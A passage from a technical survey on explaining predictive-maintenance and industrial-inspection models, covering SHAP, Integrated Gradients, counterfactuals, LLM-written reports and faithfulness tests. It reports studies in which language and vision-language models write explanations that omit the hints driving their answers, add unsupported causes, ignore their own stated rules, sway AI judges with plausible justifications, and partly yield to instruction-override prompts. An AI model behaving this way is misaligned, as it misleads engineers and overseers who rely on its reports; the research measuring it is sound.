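Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version because an input the model does not use should get no credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same point with two inputs that agree only some of the time. The main objection is that interventional SHAP feeds the model impossible combinations of inputs, such as a motor at full speed that draws no current. The model was not trained on such combinations,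 so its output for them may be meaningless. In chip factories, the substituted measurements can describe a production route that no wafer would take. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) proposes a variant of SHAP to avoid this problem and dependence on an arbitrary reference.

Chen and colleagues found that each version can be the better choice. They replaced each loan applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes determining the response, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. The interventional version therefore suits a developer who needs to know what will happen to the model if sensor A fails, while the conditional version is more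 useful to an engineer looking for every reading that carries information about a problem.

With duplicate sensors, the interventional result also depends on how the model happened to learn to use them. A second model might use the average of A and B, with the risk rising in proportion to it. As long as the sensors agree, this model raises the same alarms as the first, but interventional SHAP gives each sensor 0.25. The difference matters if B drifts, because only the second model's output will then be wrong.

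A study that reports only that it "used SHAP" doesn't specify what its attributions measure. TreeSHAP alone comes in two versions, one interventional and one that estimates conditional values from the way the training data passed through the trees. The second only approximates conditional SHAP. A sensor that appears in none of the trees gets 0, however closely its readings track those of a sensor that does. Sarpong and Commey want authors to name the version and the reference they used.

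### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the input. It moves all readings together from the reference to their actual values in small steps. At each step it measures how steeply the prediction rises with each reading:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is the actual reading, xᵢ′ is the reference reading, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. According to Sarpong and Commey, software typically uses 20 to 300 steps. Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction at the reference.

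To apply this to the earlier example, let vibration v and temperature t run from 0 (normal) to 1 (the current reading), and suppose the predicted risk is:

f = 0.10 + 0.20v + 0.10t + 0.20vt²

This gives the same four risks as before: 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60. Along the path, the slope for vibration, 0.20 + 0.20t², averages about 0.27, and the slope for temperature, 0.10 + 0.40vt, averages about 0.23. These averages are the Integrated Gradients attributions, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 from SHAP. The results differ because SHAP uses only the four combinations of normal and high readings, while Integrated Gradients also depends on the model's output between them. At the current reading alone, the slopes are 0.40 for vibration and 0.50 for temperature, so a simple gradient method would rank temperature first.

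The choice of reference can hide the cause of an alarm. The formula multiplies each slope by the distance from the reference, so a sensor at its reference value always gets an attribution of 0. Many programs use a reference of zero for every input by default. With that default, if a pump has lost all pressure and the gauge reads 0 bar, the pressure gets an attribution of 0 even if its loss caused the alarm. The path from the reference to the actual readings can also include combinations that never occur in operation, such as those halfway between a stopped machine and one at full load.

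### Occlusion over time windows

An alarm may depend on when something happened as well as on which sensor recorded it. Two hours of readings from ten sensors, taken once a second, contain 72,000 values, and computing an attribution for each would be slow and the result hard to read. Software can instead divide the history into ten-minute windows and compute one attribution for each of the 120 combinations of sensor and window.

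Occlusion then works much as it does for images. The program replaces one sensor's readings in one window with normal values and runs the model again. If the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.35 when it replaces the vibration readings between 10:20 and 10:30, that window gets an attribution of 0.25. As with two cracks on one board, the method misses two bursts of vibration if either alone is enough for an alarm. Applying SHAP to the windows solves this because it also replaces both together, but it needs many more runs.

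Researchers disagree about how to divide the sensor history. TimeSHAP merges the early readings into one block, on the assumption that the network relies mainly on recent ones. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) warns that this assumption may not always hold, and slow wear seems a likely exception. WindowSHAP divides the whole history into windows. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) objects that windows of this kind do not reflect how sensors change together. In a compressor, for example, pressure may drop at 10:20 while the temperature starts to climb only at 10:50. GroupSegment-SHAP groups sensors that vary together and divides each group's history where its statistical behaviour changes. It did better than five other versions of SHAP in deletion tests, which remove the parts ranked most important, but none of the four datasets concerned machine failures.

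A gradual trend is difficult for all these methods because it spans many windows. If a bearing warms by two degrees a week for ten weeks, putting normal values into week five creates a sudden dip that no real bearing would show. Jutte and colleagues instead split the signal into components, such as its trend and changes in amplitude, and calculate a SHAP value for each. They demonstrated this on a model that predicts remaining useful life.

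### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the outcome, for example "the alarm would clear if vibration were normal". Unlike the attributions above, it takes the alarm threshold into account. In the example with a risk of 0.60, returning vibration to normal lowers the risk to 0.20, and returning temperature to normal lowers it to 0.30. Either change clears the alarm if the threshold is 0.50, but only the vibration change does if the threshold is 0.25.

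Counterfactuals can also contradict an attribution list. When the reference was a hot-running machine, temperature received an attribution of 0 because this machine was no hotter than the reference. But cooling this machine to a normal temperature would still clear an alarm with a threshold of 0.50.

Software usually searches for the smallest change that clears the alarm, and without further limits it may suggest something physically impossible. An alarm on a truck might clear if its odometer showed 100,000 kilometres less, or an alarm on a motor might clear if a bearing were colder than the air around it. If two sensors measure the same temperature, the software might change only one of the readings. To prevent this, developers can hold constant any values that nobody can change, make linked readings change together and restrict the search to states that the machine has been in. A physical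 model of the machine is better still, because past data rarely cover every possible state.

Even a feasible change may not fix the fault. A technician could point a fan at the temperature sensor, which would clear the alarm but leave the bearing just as worn. The loan experiment has the same limitation because it measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, not whether the applicants became more likely to repay.

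### From a reading to the cause of a fault

Suppose a blocked filter reduces the flow of oil to a bearing, the bearing heats up, and the model raises an alarm because of the temperature. A list of sensor attributions that ranks temperature first correctly describes what triggered the alarm, but the fault is in the filter. If the filter has no sensor, it cannot appear on the list.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) gives a similar example in which a milling or cutting machine overheats. The explanation attributes the alarm to temperature, but diagnosis still requires finding out whether the cause is the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle.

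The word "interventional" can be misleading. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between an object's real temperature and the number a program receives, and interventional SHAP changes only the number. It can show that the number affects the prediction, but not what heated the bearing. In maintenance, the fault often causes the reading rather than the reverse.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds knowledge of cause and effect to the calculation. An engineer might specify, for instance, that a heavier load increases both vibration and temperature. The method can then separate the load's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through vibration and temperature. But the result still explains the prediction rather than the fault, and its accuracy depends on how well the engineer understands the machine.

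Studies do not always keep this distinction. *CLAIRE* (2026), which analyses semiconductor production data, claims to identify the "true root causes" of faults by finding the features that are statistically responsible for them, though it acknowledges that experts would have to add process knowledge before anyone could act on the results. Amin, Brown and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI)*. They used data from pumps at a nuclear power station and turned SHAP results into sentences for engineers. In a model of bearing wear, the flow through the pump ranked highest. A sentence about the "impact" of flow could easily sound like a claim that flow wears out the bearing, but they point out that SHAP cannot establish such a causal link.

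To claim that the blocked filter caused the alarm, an engineer would need other evidence. They could use a physical model to check whether reduced oil flow would heat the bearing by the observed amount and at the observed speed. They could also replace the filter and see whether the temperature returns to normal under the same load, which must be the same because the machine also cools while it is stopped for the repair. A teardown could confirm that the filter was blocked, but that alone would be weak evidence if healthy machines often have equally dirty filters. It is therefore best to combine a teardown with one of the other two checks.

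In their survey, Cummins and colleagues describe a study of gas compressors in which Steurtewagen and colleagues checked explanations against maintenance records. A model made of decision trees detected the faults, SHAP ranked the features, and the researchers compared the ranking with the reports that accompanied each fault. This comparison provides much better evidence than a ranking that merely looks sensible, although a report may record only the mechanic's best guess.

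### Scania trucks

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) uses data from 33,641 Scania trucks to predict failures of an engine component that the public dataset does not name. The data consist of the trucks' specifications and 107 features that accumulate over time, such as counters. The researchers took only the last readout from each truck and trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, to sort the trucks into five classes from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail).

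The dataset assigns a cost to each kind of mistake. Classifying a truck that is about to fail as healthy costs 500, while classifying a healthy truck as about to fail costs 10. On the 5,045 test trucks, the model's total cost was 37,733, compared with 39,123 for the best earlier result. The model correctly put 51 of the 60 class 4 trucks in that class, but it also put 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks there. Only about one in sixty of the trucks it assigned to class 4 belonged there. Putting every truck in class 4 would have cost 49,671, exactly the score the study lists for one earlier method. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms make the system resemble ordinary preventive maintenance.

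SHAP ranked time_step, the time of the readout, as the most important feature. High values pushed the prediction towards healthy, and medium to low values pushed it towards imminent failure. One would expect the opposite for a part that wears out. One possible reason is that a truck's record stops when the component fails, while the records of healthy trucks continue to the end of the study. The model may then have learned to associate long records with healthy trucks, which reflects how the data were collected rather than how the part wears.

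The error rates are consistent with this. The model put 14% of the healthy trucks in the training data into class 4, compared with 60% of those in the test data. That could happen if the test records end earlier, but overfitting (learning details that apply only to the training data) could also explain it. A developer could investigate by retraining the model without time_step. SHAP helped by highlighting a suspicious feature, but it could not show why the model relied on it.

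The rest of the ranking is harder to use. The features have names such as 666_0 and 397_3, so an engineer cannot judge whether they make physical sense. Several come from the same histogram and are probably correlated, so their order may depend on the version of SHAP. The study does not state which version or reference it used, or check the explanations against confirmed faults. The repair records show whether and when the component failed, but not what the mechanic found.

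### A valve in a dairy plant

Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, measured the vibration of a rotary valve that a pilot dairy plant replaced every year regardless of its condition. They trained classifiers on 1,029 records from an old valve and its replacement, and tested them on another 258. One classifier was an explainable boosting machine, an inherently interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs. It classified all 258 test records correctly, and its explanations identified the rule that separated normal records from anomalous ones.

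But the researchers had written that rule themselves. Because nobody has established how a worn valve vibrates, they labelled a record as anomalous whenever the overall vibration was 0.5 mm/s or less, reasoning that a running rotor normally vibrates more. The cutoff was close to the median, so 45% of the records counted as anomalous. Because the researchers calculated the overall vibration from readings already in the dataset, the model learned to reproduce a simple calculation, and the explanation correctly recovered it. Neither result is evidence that the valve was worn. The plant removed the old valve right after the recording, so someone could have measured the wear, but the researchers labelled the valve's condition only by its time in service.

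## Explanations written by language models

A ranked list of sensors is hard to use for anyone who doesn't know what the numbers mean. Some developers therefore have a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, write the explanation in ordinary sentences. The result reads like an engineer's note, but it may contain claims that aren't based on any measurement or calculation. The language model's input determines what the text can accurately describe. The model may receive only another model's results, or those results along with pages from a manual or entries from a database. It may also receive the photograph and do the inspection itself.

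### Turning attributions into prose

In the simplest arrangement, the prediction is finished before the language model starts:

1. The maintenance model calculates a failure risk from the sensor readings.
2. SHAP or another method calculates the attributions.
3. Software puts the risk, the attributions and the sensor names into a prompt.
4. The language model writes the report.

The language model has no access to the machine or to the maintenance model's internals. Its text can correctly describe the maintenance model if the attributions are right and the text repeats them accurately. Anything else in the text comes from what the language model learned about machines in general during training.

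For the earlier machine with high vibration and temperature, a supported report would be: "The predicted failure risk is 0.60, compared with 0.10 for a normal machine. Vibration accounts for 0.30 of the difference and temperature for 0.20." But the language model might write: "Bearing wear is causing high vibration and overheating, which has raised the failure risk to 0.60. Replace the bearing."

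The second version keeps the sensors in the right order, but nobody measured any wear. As with the blocked filter, the real cause could be something else, here a lack of oil, and a new bearing would then soon fail too. The engineer can't tell from the wording which parts of the report come from the attributions and which are guesses.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, tried to prevent a language model from adding unsupported statements to inspection reports on steel surfaces. A classifier assigns each photograph to one of six types of defect, and fixed rules choose between accept, rework, reject and human review. The language model cannot change this decision. It receives a record with the defect type, the classifier's confidence, its margin over the second most likely type, the severity, the decision and some metadata. A program compares the finished report with this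 record. If a field is missing or wrong, or the program detects an unsupported statement, the operator gets a standard template filled in from the record.

In a test with 100 records covering all six defect types, every report passed. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The template was never used, so the test did not show whether the program would catch a bad report. Checking that would require planting errors in the reports, and Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya call for such tests before production use.

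A report can also match the record when the record is wrong. The system takes the severity from a table that rates every scratch as low, so a report that describes a deep scratch as minor would pass. The classifier identified 268 of 270 clean test images correctly, but only 33.70% after strong blurring, noise and changes in brightness. The program cannot detect a misclassified image, because it compares the text only with the record. The confidence rule offers some protection, since in the clean test it sent 237 of the 270 images to human review, including both errors.

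### Retrieving manuals and knowledge graphs

A report about causes or repairs needs information that attributions do not contain. Retrieval software can supply some of it by searching the plant's documents for passages related to the alarm and adding them to the prompt. If the pump's manual lists bearing wear as a common cause of heat and vibration, the report can cite the page so that the engineer can check what the manual says. The citation does not show whether this particular bearing is worn, and the manual may describe an older version of the pump.

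Some systems instead retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named links between entries, such as a dataset and the task it serves. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several models predict whether a placement will succeed. The graph holds information about the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, along with explanations of the models' results.

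To answer a question, the language model GPT-4o first picks the relevant kinds of entry and then the entries to start from. Software returns what the graph contains about them, and GPT-4o can then request more. The search stops when GPT-4o signals that it has enough information or when nothing new is found. When the researchers asked which tasks a certain dataset influences, the system followed the links and correctly named screw placement as the only one. It would have given the same answer if someone had forgotten to enter a second task in the graph.

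A gap in the graph can also distort an answer. When the researchers asked which task was easier, the system chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because it took the absence of models linked to picking as evidence about the robot's work. The researchers had wanted it to ask what "easier" meant.

Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the system's answers. Each rated eight answers from a developer's point of view and eight from a worker's, in order of increasing complexity. They scored each answer from one to five on helpfulness and understandability, on structure and on length. Ratings for helpfulness and understandability were middling to high in both roles. The developer ratings were slightly higher and more uniform, while the worker ratings for length fell as the questions became more complex. Participants wanted a short summary followed by the details. Bayer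 and colleagues do not show that any of the worker ratings came from shop-floor staff.

The researchers had checked that the answers were correct, so the ratings concern only how the answers were presented. Ratings of clarity and usefulness do not measure whether people make correct decisions. A test of people's decisions would have to include some wrong answers.

Bayer and colleagues also tested the system itself on a separate set of 24 difficult questions. It corrected most false premises and reliably rejected clearly off-topic questions. When a question was ambiguous, it usually picked one meaning without asking. It often gave guidance for actions it could not carry out, and some prompts designed to override its instructions partly succeeded. The answers were judged qualitatively, so there are no error rates.

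### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so a single network can judge a part and describe the defect. It converts the photograph into lists of numbers, processes them together with the question and generates the answer word by word. Anyone holding the part can check whether the description is true, but even a true description may not be faithful to how the model reached its judgment.

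Some systems combine a language model with a separate detector. According to *GenAU* (2026), AnomalyGPT, an early model for describing industrial defects, gets the defect's location from such a detector. An anomaly map displayed beside its text therefore does not show what the language model based that text on.

Training data can also teach a model to write reasons it did not need to reach its answer. *MMR-AD* (2026), a large dataset for training and testing, contains sample reasoning written by a vision-language model. Because that model might struggle to find the defects, the researchers first drew a red box around each one. They kept only texts that gave the correct location. A model trained on these texts learns to describe a search for the defect, although the model that wrote them had already been shown where it was.

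*MMAD* (2024), a benchmark with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 industrial images, is the usual starting point for measuring these models. GPT-4o averaged 74.9% when the benchmark came out. In *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026), a much smaller model reached 87.12%, although its developers had trained it on a fifth of the benchmark. It scored above 93% on both tasks about the object itself but only 75.39% on whether there was an anomaly, its lowest result. Its average is therefore a poor guide to how well it would sort good parts from bad ones.

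Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMAD*, made a harder successor with 410 images, 4,510 multiple-choice questions and 7,380 open questions. They concentrated on models small enough to run on a factory's own computers and included two commercial models for comparison, so the results do not cover the largest current models. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that some of the models answered correctly:

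| Model | All questions | Defects, one image | Defects, with a good part for comparison | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 72.71 | 65.37 | 70.85 | 64.39 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.65 | 76.22 | 73.66 | 58.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.31 | 76.59 | 84.88 | 86.02 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.26 | 74.15 | 79.63 | 76.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.75 | 86.10 | 86.83 | 97.07 |

Open questions, which are closer to writing an inspection report, were harder. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and human judges agreed with it in 93.8% of the cases they checked. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 3.12 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.71. The small models scored clearly better on relevance and clarity than on technical accuracy and completeness, so good writing is poor evidence that a report is correct.

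The wording of a question could reverse a model's assessment. Arunan and colleagues showed a model a cable with exposed copper wires. The model described the damage when asked a neutral question, but described intact insulation when asked to confirm that there were no major defects. A busy inspector might well ask for that kind of confirmation.

In *AnomalyJev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 11,586 defect descriptions from 11 models against the labelled type and location of each defect. They scored each description separately for correctness and completeness. If a part has a scratch at the top left, "there is a defect" scores 1 for correctness and 0.5 for completeness, while "a dent at the top left" scores 0.5 and 0.75. They call the correctness score "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the text is right about the part.

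Models built for anomaly detection averaged 0.503 for correctness and general-purpose models 0.439, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the models did poorly on a dataset that includes missing, extra or misplaced parts, each averaging between 0.36 and 0.49 for completeness. A correct verdict alone earns at least 0.5, so every model must have got some verdicts wrong.

### Stated reasons and what drives the answer

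*O-VAD* (2026), a system for inspecting industrial video, produces a written trace of its reasoning, which its developers describe as "providing full interpretability". The trace shows which results one stage passes to the next, but not whether the reasons the model wrote within a stage determined its output there. Researchers have tested this in other vision-language models by changing the input, though so far mostly with everyday or artificial images.

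In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 images of coloured polygons for which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named the right colour, and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation did not mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither hint. The explanations mentioned a hint more often even though more of the answers were wrong, and most mentioned only the written hint.

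In a factory, the marks might be a chalk arrow left by an earlier inspector, and the written hint might be a note that the part had passed before. Requiring the model to list its evidence and any hints first did not reduce wrong answers in these two tests. On 40 of the polygon images, no hint went unmentioned, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the share of wrong answers rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

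*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines whether explanations from eight models mention the objects that affect their answers. The researchers used an image editor to delete one object from each picture, then measured how much the probabilities of the answers changed and checked whether the explanation mentioned the object. Across more than 5,000 pairs of images, explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a great deal, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had little effect. Surprisingly, explanations written after answering matched these changes better than reasoning written beforehand.

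Models may not follow their own stated rules either. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compared models' answers with rules the same models had given, and found that people follow such rules but the models do not. An inspection model's statement that it rejects scratches longer than two millimetres would therefore need testing on scratches of different lengths.

### Checks on generated reports

The simplest way to check a report is to link each number to the sensor, the time and the stored value. Software can then verify the number, and the engineer can open the original curve. Statements from a manual can link to the page and edition. In the bearing example, every number would pass this check, and the software would flag the claim of wear only if it also required a source for statements without numbers.

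A report can have separate, fixed fields for the predicted risk, the attributions, the advice from the manual and the confirmed cause. The confirmed cause field stays empty until a technician has inspected the machine, and the language model has no write access to it.

A model-written report should say when evidence is missing, but models do not reliably do this. In tests by Arunan and colleagues, one model gave a voltage rating for a medicine capsule. It is safer for ordinary software to check for the required readings before it calls the language model, and to return a fixed message if any are missing. This check does not help when the readings are present but do not answer the question.

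A second AI model could check the reports, but good writing may sway it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models wrong answers about images, with and without an explanation. A plausible justification lowered the rate at which the models rejected these answers by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8 points. The checking model should therefore assess the verdict before it receives the explanation, or compare individual claims with known facts, as Wang and colleagues do.

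Developers can alter the inputs to test where the text comes from. A developer can swap the attributions of vibration and temperature in the record and generate the report again. If the new report still puts vibration first, the language model is not following the record. For a retrieval system, the developer can change a value in a test copy of the manual and see whether the answer changes with it. For a vision-language model, the developer can edit the defect out of the photograph and see whether it disappears from the description. The editing may affect the answer, so the developer should also test a copy that has been run through the editor without removing anything.

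## How to test whether an explanation reflects the model

Researchers test heatmaps and sensor rankings by removing the inputs ranked highest, adding a little noise to the inputs, randomizing the model's weights or retraining the model, and then measuring how much the prediction or the explanation changes. They also compare heatmaps with defects that people have outlined, but this tests whether a heatmap locates the defect rather than whether it reflects the model.

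### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes inputs in the order in which the explanation ranks them and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, removing the first few inputs should change the output a great deal. For a classifier, researchers usually summarise the results as the area under the curve (AUC):

Deletion AUC = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top fraction f) df

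Here x is the image, c is the class the model predicted for it, P is the probability the model gives that class, and f is the fraction of pixels removed. A lower value is better.

Suppose a classifier gives a casting a 0.90 probability of being defective, and a developer removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those a heatmap ranks highest. With one heatmap, the probability drops to 0.20 after the first quarter, then to 0.10, where it stays, for an AUC of about 0.23. With another, it drops to 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10, for an AUC of about 0.59. The first heatmap was much better at finding the pixels that the prediction depended on.

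An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher AUC is better. Neither this AUC nor the one from a deletion test means much alone, because both also depend on how confident the model was and how easily it loses that confidence. The developer should therefore repeat the test on the same model with the pixels in random order for comparison.

A deletion test "removes" a pixel by replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can change which explanation scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose sensor A reads 5 and has a weight of 1, while sensor B reads 1 and has a weight of 3. Setting A to zero changes the output by 5 and setting B to zero changes it by 3, so a test that uses zeros favours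 ranking A first. Adding 1 to A changes the output by 1 and adding 1 to B changes it by 3, so a test that disturbs both readings equally favours ranking B first. In the proof, replacing inputs with zeros favours Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, while adding noise favours plain gradients. An explanation method can therefore score well on a deletion test because it alters inputs in the same way as the test.

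A good deletion score shows that the output changes strongly when the highly ranked inputs are replaced with the chosen values, but not how the network computed that output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither deletion nor insertion constrains the internal computation, and that an empty black image can produce high confidence. The score is also weaker evidence when developers have optimised for it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents an explanation method trained directly on the deletion and insertion scores, so a plant would need a different test to judge that method.

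### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared popular heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a model nor training data, and found some strikingly similar. This could easily mislead an inspector, because an edge detector also highlights scratches.

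One test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculates the heatmap each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the model should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap even when all the weights were random. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and checks whether its heatmaps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

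With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird in one of the photographs remained recognisable in the heatmap after several more randomisation steps. The method multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the reference, so the object's shape stays visible even if the slopes are meaningless. A developer who judged by eye could mistake a randomised network's heatmap for a trained network's.

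Whether a method passes can depend on how the researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues say Grad-CAM passes, but by structural similarity its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the way of randomising the weights also matters. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the usual procedure of starting at the output layer.

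Even clearly passing this test shows only that the heatmap depends on the model's weights. Jia and colleagues saw blobs in their Grad-CAM maps that hardly changed from wafer to wafer. These blobs might well pass the test because they differed between networks.

### Small changes to the input

Two photographs of the same part are never quite identical, so an explanation that changes completely because of slight noise is of little use to an engineer. Researchers test for this by adding small disturbances to the input and comparing the explanations before and after. One common measure is Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both explanations rank the inputs by importance in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

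A high similarity score shows that an explanation is stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues rotated their wafer maps by up to 15 degrees, shifted them by up to three pixels and added noise. The median similarity was about 0.99 for DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM and 0.93 for ViT-Tiny with attention rollout. But a heatmap that follows the defect moves with the wafer, so a direct comparison can score it lower than a fixed blob. Developers could correct for this by rotating and shifting the heatmap back before comparing. They should also check that the prediction has stayed the same, since a faithful explanation ought to change if the prediction does.

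Random noise is a fairly mild disturbance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work in which deliberately chosen changes, too small for people to notice, altered the heatmaps.

### Retraining with another random seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as its starting weights. Retraining with another seed can produce a network that is just as accurate but uses its inputs differently. Comparing explanations from the two networks shows whether the ranking of inputs stays the same after retraining. This matters to a plant that updates its model every few months, because technicians who see the top-ranked sensor change from pressure to temperature may think something has happened to the machine.

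Two networks may rely on duplicate sensors to different degrees, so their explanations can disagree even if both are faithful. A developer can investigate by running deletion tests with each ranking on both networks. If each ranking works well on its own network and poorly on the other, the networks probably rely on different inputs. If a ranking does no better than random order on its own network, the problem is more likely the explanation method.

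Two networks trained on the same flawed records can agree because both learned the same shortcut, such as relying on outdoor temperature in a plant whose faults all happened in winter.

### Comparison with a marked defect

If people have outlined the defects in the test images, developers can measure how well a heatmap matches the outlines. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the heatmap and outline share divided by the total area they cover. A high value shows that the heatmap can direct an inspector to the right place. It is evidence of localisation and perhaps plausibility, but not of faithfulness, because the model may not have used what is there. Poolpol and colleagues make this point about breast scans, where a heatmap may overlap with a lesion merely because of the structure of the image or how software prepared it.

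Low overlap can be misleading too. If a classifier relies on a shadow beside the solder joint, a faithful heatmap should highlight the shadow. A developer who chose the explanation method with the highest overlap might reject the one that revealed this problem.

A deletion test can make the outline more informative. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which concerns models that label every pixel, removes the highest-ranked pixels inside the marked area and, separately, those outside it. In an inspection version, removing the inside pixels might lower a score from 0.90 to 0.30, a 67% drop, while removing the outside pixels might lower it to 0.81, a 10% drop. The defect would then affect the score much more than its surroundings do. The opposite result would suggest that the model relies on the background.

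Sensor data rarely come with the fault marked, but researchers can generate artificial data with a known pattern. Kim and Park did this to test GroupSegment-SHAP, which scored 24.4% higher than the next best method on intersection over union (IoU) with the planted patterns. Such a test assumes that the model learned to use the planted pattern and not something that happens to accompany it.

### An audit of wafer-map classifiers

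In May 2026, Jia and colleagues published an audit that used several of these tests on semiconductor wafer maps. They divided the 172,950 labelled maps in WM-811K into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping each production lot in a single split. Wafers from one lot often have similar defects, so a network trained on part of a lot would score misleadingly well on the rest.

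They compared four networks: ResNet18+CBAM, DenseNet121, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. They explained ViT-Tiny's predictions with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers. They explained the other networks' predictions with Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps of a late layer. They trained each network three times with different seeds. One Swin-Tiny run failed to learn, so they replaced it with a run from another seed. The deletion tests covered 198 wafers per run, 22 from each of the nine classes.

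With removed pixels set to zero, the average deletion AUC (lower means a more faithful heatmap) was 0.211 for ViT-Tiny, 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.525 for DenseNet121. The networks ranked in the same order in every set of runs. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 80% compared with 90% for ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, so choosing the most accurate network would not have given the plant the most faithful heatmap.

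Jia and colleagues carried out further checks on one run of each network. The table shows the deletion AUC for each ranking and replacement:

| Network and its heatmap method | Own heatmap, pixels set to zero | Random order, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Own heatmap, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
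| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

For ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest had no more effect than removing pixels at random. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of the pixels lowered ResNet18+CBAM's confidence by only 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny. An inspector could have looked at hundreds of Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18+CBAM or DenseNet121 without learning anything about what the network relied on.

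The difference came mainly from the explanation method, not the network. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, the AUC rose to 0.492, which is again no better than random. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the model's confidence, scored about 0.1 on all four networks, so each network depended on pixels that an explanation method could find. The ranking was unchanged on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy is unlikely to explain its good result. But RISE has an advantage in this test because both set hidden pixels to zero.

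### Why blurring reversed the order

When the researchers removed pixels by blurring them instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18+CBAM scored best and ViT-Tiny fell to second worst, because blurring does not completely remove a compact defect. Suppose a map stores 0 for the background, 1 for a working chip and 2 for a failed one. Setting a cluster of failed chips to 0 erases it. Blurring mixes each chip with its neighbours and might leave values around 1.5, so the classifier can still detect a cluster. Attention rollout often concentrates on such clusters, so it scores lower when the test leaves them partly intact.

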